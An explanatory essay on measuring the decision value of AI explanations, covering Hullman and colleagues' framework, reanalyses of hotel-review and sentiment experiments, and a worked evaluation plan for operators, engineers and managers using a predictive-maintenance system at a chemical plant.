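A behavioral value can also exceed the supposed ceiling. A doctor with *e* = 0.5 who biopsies everyone scores 0.3. If an explanation leads her to biopsy only the high-risk quarter, she gains 0.275, although the information is worth only 0.075. The other 0.2 comes from no longer biopsying everyone, and she could have gained it without the explanation by biopsying nobody. Evaluators should therefore compare people's scores with R(nothing) as well as with each other. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that a score below this baseline gives no evidence that people got anything useful from what they saw.

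### Estimating the ceiling

With real data, the ceiling must be estimated. No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who had memorised the answer to each one would appear perfect. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases until the score on new cases is close to that on the old ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, instead train an algorithm to predict the state and treat its probabilities as the ideal reasoner's.

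The estimated value of the information depends on the algorithm. For diagnosing heart problems from chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated it at 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. A better algorithm might raise the estimate further. The ceiling is also too low for professionals who know things that aren't in the data, such as how the patient looked when she walked in.

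They used the same X-rays to test whether AI could add information to that in radiologists' reports. Each of five AI models added at least 20% of the total available information to what the reports provided. But the researchers had reduced each report to a label of positive, negative or uncertain, and they defined heart problems by blood tests that the radiologists hadn't been asked to predict. Some of the information the AI appeared to add may have been in the reports and lost in the labelling.

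Guo and colleagues also designed an explanation based on complementary value. In an experiment, 421 participants estimated house prices, saw an AI's prediction and revised their estimates. Some saw a SHAP table highlighting the features that gave the AI information people tended to miss. One of the two AIs used two features that the researchers had deliberately made hard for participants to interpret, and the other did not.

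| Reduction in percentage error | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the two obscure features | 5.96 points | 5.88 points | 6.94 points |
| AI without them | 6.33 points | 6.22 points | 5.31 points |

The highlights helped when the AI had information that people lacked and seem to have done harm when it had no such information. Ordinary SHAP tables made almost no difference with either AI. The researchers built the information gap into the task, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often such gaps occur. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea by training language models to read a text and point out useful information that a decision-maker has not used.

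### What the reanalyses found

The revised paper applies the framework to two published experiments and a simulated audit. In each, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0, so values are changes in accuracy.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the published experiment with the largest effect. Online workers, 80 per condition, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews in the dataset were fake, and a simple classifier identified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Workers were right 51.1% of the time without help, 61.9% when shown the classifier's answer, and 72.5% when also shown a heatmap of influential words. Hullman and colleagues put the behavioral value of the heatmaps at 0.10, compared with 0.07 for heatmaps that highlighted random words.

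Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which words the heatmap highlighted. Lai and Tan report that people followed the classifier in 78.7% of cases with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. The classifier was 87% accurate, so someone who followed it in a random 78.7% of cases and did the opposite in the rest would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71% of the time. That is close to people's actual 72.5%, so the heatmaps seem to have helped mainly by making people more likely to follow a good classifier. People did slightly better (74.6%) when they were told the classifier's accuracy and given no explanation.

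The gain looks even smaller next to what people could have scored by copying the classifier. Guessing would score 0.5 and copying every answer would score 0.87, so the classifier's answers alone could add 0.37. People with heatmaps gained about 0.22 of that 0.37.

In the sentiment experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked about 100 people per condition to judge whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. They chose reviews on which the AI's accuracy, 84%, was close to that of unaided people. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The reanalysis found behavioral values near zero.

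Persuasion can explain this result too. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's preferred answer on beer reviews made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Following the classifier more often made people more accurate on the hotel reviews because the classifier was far better than they were, but following the AI couldn't help much when it was no better than people. People did have room to improve on Bansal and colleagues' task, which used unambiguous reviews that a careful reader should be able to classify.

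For the audit, Hullman and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor saw a text and a model's continuation of it and had to decide whether the model was toxic. Adding descriptions of five features from a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy by 0.04.

No person took part in this audit. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, wrote the feature descriptions and made the decisions. The instructions also differed between conditions, giving Qwen3-14B the role of "model security analyst" only when it had the features. That difference could account for some of the 0.04. The result shows how to apply the framework to an audit, but it isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders help human auditors.

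### Telling people how they will be scored

An experimenter can calculate a behavioral value with a different utility from the one participants pursue. Suppose the experimenter tells doctors only to be accurate but scores them with *e* = 0.2. Without information, the doctors will biopsy nobody, because 70% of patients are healthy, and score 0.2. With it, they will biopsy the high-risk quarter of patients and score 0.35. The measured gain will be 0.15, three times what the information is worth to a doctor who knows the scoring rule.

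Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision, including the possible actions and states, the prior probabilities and the scoring rule. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings. Only ten of those 39 met this standard in at least one condition.

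They also recommend judging a decision by what the person could have known. A biopsy on a patient with an 80% chance of disease is the right choice for a doctor with *e* = 0.5, even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

The simulated audit does not meet this standard. Neither set of instructions given to Qwen3-14B specified what share of the models was toxic or how its answers would be scored. It may have required strong evidence before calling a model toxic, and the extra features may simply have reduced how much evidence it required.

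### When nobody can state the utilities

It can be hard to put numbers on outcomes. The fraud researchers had to estimate their weights from sales records and conversations, and doctors may disagree about how bad a missed disease is. Hullman and colleagues argue that an evaluator can test a whole class of scoring rules instead of choosing one.

To compare two sources of information about a yes-or-no state such as disease, it is enough to compare their value at every threshold between 0 and 1. The comparison uses *V-shaped scoring rules*, each of which has one threshold probability at which the best action changes, like *e* in the biopsy example. Any decision about the same state can be built from these rules, so a source that is worth at least as much as another at every threshold is at least as good for every decision about that state, whatever the utilities.

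A hospital can sometimes choose a model without first agreeing on how harmful a missed case is. For example, Guo and colleagues found that one of their five X-ray models, a vision transformer, added more to the radiologists' reports than the other four at every threshold they tested.

Often, though, neither option is better in every situation. Suppose a second source of information raises the probability of disease to 0.55 in half of cases and lowers it to 0.05 in the other half.

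| Value of *e* | Original information | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

Doctors who would accept four unnecessary biopsies to find one case should prefer the second source, while those who would accept only one should prefer the original, and there is no mathematical basis for giving one group's preference more weight.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest using the lowest value of the information at any threshold as a cautious estimate. Over the full range from 0 to 1, this estimate is always zero, because a doctor with a threshold of 0 biopsies everyone no matter what she learns. It becomes useful if stakeholders can agree on a narrower range. If every doctor's threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the original information is worth at least 0.05 to each of them. Asking for a range is easier than asking for an exact number.

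Varying the threshold changes how much each mistake matters, but not the question or the data. A lender wants to know whether a loan will be repaid, while a refused applicant wants to know what would get her approved, and changing the threshold can't turn one question into the other. The method also leaves out the time people spend reading an explanation, unless the evaluator subtracts a separate penalty for it. Hullman describes the approach as a way to "generalize slightly" and accepts that choosing which decision to study remains subjective.

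### Goals that are not a single choice

Some explanations help people only later. A trainee who studies why a model flagged certain scans may decide no better today but need less help next month. Scoring only today's decision would miss this benefit, so the evaluator can also score later cases decided without the explanation, as in the Social Security experiment.

Contesting a decision is harder to reduce to one choice. Hullman and colleagues model a refused loan applicant as someone who chooses new details for her application, and whose utility falls with the square of the gap between the result she wants and the one she gets. This model ignores whether she could make the changes and how much effort they would take. They also mention a version in which she sees several possible changes and decides whether any is worth the effort.

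Neither version fits an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake. She has to decide whether to appeal, then find evidence and persuade a reviewer, who makes their own decision. An evaluator could still measure one step. For example, some applicants' records could contain a payment wrongly marked as missed, and the evaluator could compare how many of them find the error and appeal with how many applicants appeal when their records are correct.

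Readers also discussed accountability in comments on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's blog post about the 2025 version. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for her mistakes may reasonably refuse to rely on even an accurate system if she can't examine it. An explanation could then be valuable because it makes her willing to use the system. The framework can handle this if the evaluator treats whether to use the system as the decision.

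Another reader argued that explanations can show respect for the people a decision affects, which could justify giving one even if it makes decisions worse by the chosen measure. Suppose a loan officer learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure, and approves the loan for that reason. If the utility counts only repayment, the explanation may have lowered the score, although many people would think it had improved the decision. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the evaluator has specified the decision wrongly, and the 2025 paper leaves such cases to future work.

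The most serious limit of the framework is that it can penalize people for correctly overriding a model when the utilities or the data are wrong. This matters because Doshi-Velez and Kim's main reason for wanting explanations was that formal objectives leave things out. A doctor who overrode the pneumonia models' rule about asthma would be right, but an evaluator who scored her predictions against the hospital records would give her a lower score. The evaluator should therefore ask people why they overrode the model and check whether their reasons reveal a fault in the utilities or the data.

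## An evaluation plan for operators, engineers and managers

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to predict when a machine will fail, so that a plant can repair it first. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that the success of such a system depends much less on how accurate its alarms are than on what people do about them. They call for measures of explanations that fit each user group's competence and goals.

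Most research in this field has gone into methods. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey by Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), reviewed 102 articles and found that SHAP was by far the most used method. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) cites another review that found significant gaps in explanations for end users. Even when researchers ask users, the evidence can be limited. For *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026), five engineers rated the usefulness of explanations for 20 incidents at 4.1 out of 5, which doesn't show whether anyone repaired a machine sooner or better.

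Pashami and colleagues call especially for more functionally grounded and human-grounded measures, but a plant's evaluation plan needs all three levels, including tests with the people who run and repair its machines.

### The case and the plan

Suppose a chemical plant has a pump that circulates cooling water. A model monitors the pump's vibration, temperature and pressure and raises an alarm when it predicts a failure. A control-room operator then has one minute to decide whether to stop the pump, which would interrupt production. An engineer then looks for the cause, and a manager decides when to repair the pump and, once a year, whether to keep the system. The pump, its costs, the thresholds in the table and all the test results for this plant are illustrative.

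| | Operator | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Stop the pump or keep it running | What is wrong with the pump, or with the model | When to repair, and whether to keep the system |
| Time available | 1 minute | 2 hours | 1 day for a repair, 1 month for the system |
| Competence to check | Reading trends, knowing the stopping procedure | Diagnosing faults, knowing how models fail | Maintenance costs, reasoning about probabilities |
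| Suitable explanation | The part at risk, with its reading beside the normal range | Each sensor's contribution over time, similar past faults, the training data | The chance of failure before each possible repair date, with costs |
| Formal minimum | Names the right part in 95% of simulated faults, within 2 seconds | Beats random explanations on two fidelity measures | On past records, machines given a 10% risk failed about 10% of the time |
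| Simplified screening task | Engineering students respond to recorded alarms in one minute | Trainee engineers predict the model's output for altered readings | Business students choose repair dates for invented machines |
| Final outcome measure | Cost of missed faults and needless stops in a simulator | Causes found, and balanced accuracy at telling sound alarms from model errors | Cost of the repair schedule, and correct decisions to keep or drop the system |
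| Comparison conditions | Alarm alone, alarm with a placebo, alarm with the explanation | Prediction alone, with a placebo, with the explanation | Fixed repair schedule, predictions alone, predictions with the explanation |

The plant should run the cheap tests first and use them only to reject explanations that fail badly.

The entries for suitable explanations are starting guesses, which plant studies can inform. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European EXPLAIN project (2022–2025), reports that power-plant operators wanted the AI to raise alerts and leave the decisions to them. They rated feature importance as the most helpful explanation because it could guide a colleague in the field to the fault. Most also found it very helpful to see what a signal should have looked like, a comparison that currently takes them a lot of manual work.

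Pashami and colleagues go too far in thinking that feature importance meets none of the needs of people making maintenance decisions, since it can help find the fault, which is one of the purposes they list. But an operator can't tell from a list of sensors how urgent the problem is or what to do next. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a dashboard that predicts workers' fatigue. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but the dashboard gave supervisors no instruction they could act on at a particular workstation.

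Some additions that sound helpful may also fail when operators have only a minute to decide. When the EXPLAIN Project added a band around a forecast to show its uncertainty, some participants understood it and others didn't. The plant should check that its operators can read such a band before putting it on the alarm screen.

### Why accuracy misleads for operators

Suppose operators respond to 200 alarms with explanation A and 200 similar alarms with explanation B. In each set, 50 alarms are real faults. Missing a fault costs €50,000 in damage and lost production, and a needless stop costs €2,000.

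| Explanation | Missed faults | Needless stops | Correct decisions | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 92% | 4 × €50,000 + 12 × €2,000 = €224,000 |
| B | 1 | 23 | 88% | 1 × €50,000 + 23 × €2,000 = €96,000 |

Operators make more correct decisions with A, but their mistakes cost more than twice as much as with B. B leads to three fewer missed faults and eleven more needless stops, so it is cheaper whenever a missed fault costs more than about 3.7 times as much as a needless stop. At this plant a missed fault costs 25 times as much, so the plant can choose B without knowing the exact costs.

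The evaluator should also calculate the cost of a simple rule: stop the pump at every alarm. This would cause 150 needless stops and cost €300,000, so operators given either explanation do better than the rule. If they did worse, the plant could save money by stopping the pump automatically.

The same thing happens with real machines. The model in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) sorted 5,045 Scania trucks into five classes according to how close a component was to failure. It classified only 36% of them correctly, mainly because it gave warnings for more than 3,000 trucks that weren't close to failing. Calling every truck healthy would have been correct 97% of the time but missed all 142 trucks that needed attention. Yet the model scored best of four published results, because the scoring penalises a missed failure far more heavily than a false warning.

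However, a cost based on a few missed faults is uncertain. If A and B were equally good, each of the five missed faults would be as likely to occur with one as with the other, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 12 times in 32, or 38% of the time. The plant has a reason to favour B but needs data on more real faults to be confident.

### Scoring an operator's response

A plant could adapt the test in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and handled three faults. One group had ordinary alarms, and a second had a system that prioritised the important ones. A third group also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had AI support as well. Because each group had one more aid than the last, the researchers could estimate what each aid added. To separate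 the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's advice, a plant would need a fifth group.

The researchers recorded how quickly people took manual control and ranked the outcome from safe to the worst accident, such as an overheated reactor. Both measures belong in the operator's test, because a fast response can be wrong. The researchers also graded overall performance, but in two of the three scenarios they gave the top grade to the fastest quarter of participants. A quarter of people would earn that grade even if everyone were dangerously slow, so a plant should use a fixed time limit, such as one minute.

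Prioritising alarms made little difference when there were few of them. In the third scenario, which filled the screen with alarms, it reduced errors (p = 0.034, one of 31 comparisons between these two groups). Amazu and colleagues also report higher response times for the group with prioritised alarms. Higher was better here, because they defined response time in this scenario as how long a person kept the reactor from overheating. The time people took to switch to manual control did not differ significantly.

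A plant should include an alarm flood in its test and compare any explanation with a better-organised alarm screen, which may give the same benefit for less money.

Some of operators' apparent mistakes are deliberate. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an operator who ignores a warning about a pump because she has a spare ready and wants to learn how reliable the system is. If the pump failed, a cost formula would count her decision as a missed fault. If operators were asked for a one-line reason after each override, the evaluator could separate such experiments from errors.

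### How many operators the test needs

Suppose operators respond correctly to 80% of alarms without an explanation and the plant wants to detect a rise to 88%. With the usual 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12] / (0.88 − 0.80)² ≈ 326

Decisions by the same operator aren't independent, because a skilled operator tends to get most of them right. If each operator makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 945 decisions, which takes 48 operators, or 96 for a comparison of two groups.

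Asking each operator for more decisions only slightly reduces the number of operators needed. The plant still needs at least 33 operators per group however many alarms each one sees, because extra alarms can't average out the differences between people.

This calculation is for the percentage of correct decisions, which was a misleading measure in the comparison of A and B. Operators missed 8% of real faults with A and 2% with B. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 real faults per group. If one alarm in four is real, that means 800 alarms per group, before allowing for repeated decisions by the same people.

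### What a smaller plant can do

Few plants have 96 operators, so the most useful change is to test each operator both with and without the explanation, which lets each person serve as their own comparison. If operators differ in skill but benefit equally from the explanation, the plant needs only 326 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 293 decisions in each condition. Fifteen operators could provide these by responding to 20 alarms with the explanation and 20 without it. A few more operators would be wise, because the formula assumes a large sample and some people will benefit more than others.

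*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses a design of this kind to measure how a written explanation from a language model affects people's trust and sense of understanding. Participants rated seven charts and images twice, in one of two orders, and the analysis accounted for the order, the scenario and whether a rating was the first or second. A plant should copy the balanced order but use two different sets of alarms, since operators would remember how they dealt with an alarm the first time. Half the operators should see each set with explanations. Operators who start with explanations may also learn something that helps them later when they have none, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

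A plant with only five or six operators can still look for large effects, pool its results with those of similar plants, or repeat the test at each training day. It should also go through every missed fault with the operator who missed it. These reviews may show that the explanation pointed to the wrong part or that nobody had time to read it, though they won't give a reliable percentage. Until the results are clearer, the plant could keep the explanation off the alarm screen and let operators open it when they want.

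### Testing engineers with planted errors

Engineers have to diagnose problems in the model as well as in the machine. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) notes that engineers can't easily see whether an opaque model relies on spurious correlations or faulty sensors, and that following bad advice could shut down a production line unnecessarily.

Pashami and colleagues describe an error that would make a good test. If a certain fault occurred only in winter in the training data, the model may learn to predict it from the outdoor temperature and then miss it in summer. To plant this error, the evaluator trains a copy of the model on records with that pattern and generates explanations from the copy. Editing an explanation to mention the temperature would test only whether engineers notice odd text, not whether the explanation method can expose a real flaw.

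Engineers who suspected every alarm would catch all the planted errors, so the test must also include alarms without planted errors. For example, a group of engineers could review 24 alarms, 16 from the normal model and eight from faulty copies.

| | Faulty alarms rejected | Sound alarms rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 5 of 8 | 1 of 16 | 78% |
| Prediction with explanation | 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 | 75% |

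The explanation made the engineers more suspicious of everything, so it would seem to help if the plant counted only the errors they caught. The evaluator should also include some of the model's real past errors, because planted errors cover only the flaws that somebody thought of.

When an alarm is correct, the outcome to measure is whether the engineer finds the right cause. Pashami and colleagues point out that a wrong diagnosis often leads to replacing a healthy part, which costs money and leaves the real fault in place. An evaluator can test engineers on past repairs with a known cause and record how often they choose the right part first.

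A test of a counterfactual explanation should score what happens to the machine after the suggested change, in a simulator or in past records, and ignore whether the prediction improves or the alarm stops. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the model would predict another 60 days of life for a pump if its bearing were 10 degrees cooler. An engineer could cool the bearing's housing and stop the alarm while the bearing continued to wear out. Pashami and colleagues warn that advice that extends a machine's predicted life but not its actual life is useless at best and probably harmful.

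### Testing managers on schedules and on the system

A manager who schedules repairs mainly needs to know how risky it is to wait. Suppose the plant has a planned shutdown in three weeks. Repairing the pump then would cost €10,000 and repairing it today would cost €30,000, while a failure before the shutdown would cost €200,000 in total. If the chance of failure before the shutdown is *p*, waiting costs on average

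€10,000 × (1 − p) + €200,000 × p

This exceeds €30,000 when *p* is above about 10.5%. If the explanation mentions only high vibration, the manager can't tell whether the pump's risk is above or below that threshold. If the model's risk estimate ranges from 5% to 20%, the manager should know that as well, because it may be worth paying for an inspection before deciding.

Real schedules involve more than one machine. Pashami and colleagues note that a company repairing a wind turbine, for example, has to coordinate spare parts, transport and staff, and plan for the weather. A realistic test would give managers a month of predictions for several machines, a limited repair crew and a list of parts in stock, and calculate the total cost of the schedule they choose.

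The comparison should include the plant's existing practice. At ArcelorMittal's steel mills in Poland, workers replaced the steel-flattening rolls after a fixed distance or time, on average more than once a day. A predictive system there would have to work better than that routine to be worth having, even if managers liked its explanations.

Deciding whether to keep the system is harder because its failures are easier to see than its successes. With explanation B, the manager sees 23 needless stops and one missed fault, while the 49 faults that operators caught show up only as routine repairs. A manager who judges the system by its false alarms could drop it even if it saves money. To test for this, the evaluator can give managers the yearly records of several invented plants, where the system pays for itself in only some of them, and count how often they make the right choice.

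### When an explanation helps one role and harms another

Suppose the plant considers showing everyone a chart of how 20 sensors contributed to each alarm.

| Share of correct decisions | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 85% | 75% |
| Engineers | 60% | 80% |
| Managers | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 71.7% | 76.7% |

The average rises by five points, although operators, who have only a minute, now get one alarm in four wrong. Giving their results more weight doesn't solve the problem. If operators count for half and the other two roles for a quarter each, the average still rises, from 75% to 76.3%.

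Setting a separate minimum for each role is safer. The plant might require that operators miss no more faults than with the alarm alone, that engineers become better at telling correct alarms from model errors, and that managers' schedules cost less than the fixed one. An explanation has to meet the minimum for every role that will see it. The chart does not meet the operators' minimum, so the plant should show it only to engineers and managers and give operators something shorter.

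For the explanations that pass, the plant can add up costs across roles if it measures them all in euros and counts how often each decision occurs. An explanation that saves €500 on each of 200 alarms a year is worth €100,000, twice as much as one that saves €5,000 on each of ten repair schedules. But savings on repairs shouldn't offset a greater risk of injury, which needs its own limit.

The minimums also have to allow for uncertainty. In the test with 15 operators, the difference between the two conditions would have a margin of error of nearly six points, so even if the test found no difference, there could be a real loss of five points. The plant should decide in advance how large a loss it will risk, and should keep using the alarm without explanations if the test can't rule out a bigger one.

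The average for a role can hide the same problem. The EXPLAIN Project suggests that experienced operators need to verify an alarm quickly, while beginners need guidance on what to do. A plant with enough operators should check that neither group does worse.

### Explanations that pass from one role to another

In practice, people often receive an explanation from a colleague. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe how this can go wrong when an engineer hands over a ranked list of influential variables and considers the matter explained. The decision-maker wants to know why one variable matters more than another, what would happen after a feasible change, and whether the data are reliable.

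*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance*, a 2025 study of metro trains in Portugal, avoids some of this by producing separate explanations for machine-learning experts and maintenance experts. In one sample, the top feature is "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window", a frequency analysis of a sensor signal. That description is accurate but would almost certainly be useless to a manager.

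To test a handover, the evaluator can have engineers study an alarm and write a short message, then ask managers to choose a repair date using only that message. Other managers would instead get the system's explanation for managers. Suppose engineers find the right cause in 80% of cases, and managers choose the best date in 75% of those cases but never when the cause is wrong. The handover then leads to the best date only 60% of the time, although each result might look acceptable in a separate test. The evaluator should also check whether the message keeps the uncertainty, since engineers can easily turn "a risk of 5% to 20%" into "it will probably be fine".

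A language model could write the message, but the message would need the same test. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the written explanation for a circuit-board inspection included the area to check and the defects to look for. It also mentioned that heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in an earlier trial, which may increase trust in the heatmap without helping anyone judge the board in front of them.

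### Re-testing after the model changes

Many plants will retrain their models regularly. The system in *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) learns from engineers' corrections and is periodically rebuilt from scratch. The paper treats its results as understandable because the model is a decision tree. But a rebuilt tree may have different rules, or many more of them, so engineers who understood the old tree may not understand the new one.

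A new model needs new tests, even if the explanation method stays the same. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises the habit of treating an explanation method as neutral and independent of the model. A method that passed the formal minimum with a decision tree could fail with a neural network.

The plant can match the amount of testing to the size of the change:

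| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining on new data | The formal minimums, plus a comparison of old and new explanations for 100 stored alarms |
| The main reason changes for more than ten of those alarms | A short test with operators and engineers, using alarms they haven't seen |
| A new type of model, a new sensor or a redesigned alarm screen | The full plan for every role affected |

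A model can also get worse when nobody has changed it, for example because a sensor drifts or the plant starts using a different raw material. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, study decision aids that become less reliable without any alert, so operators have to notice the decline themselves. The EXPLAIN Project recommends tracking error rates, users' trust and the consistency of explanations after deployment. It also advises measuring the model's accuracy separately from the quality of its explanations, because operators often don't distinguish between the two. If operators start ignoring alarms, separate records can show whether the predictions or the explanations got worse.

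The plant could also check operators directly through quarterly drills, giving them a few simulated alarms, some with wrong predictions, and comparing their responses with earlier ones. It should hold at least one drill in summer and one in winter, because a model that learned to predict a fault from cold weather might pass every test until the weather changed.
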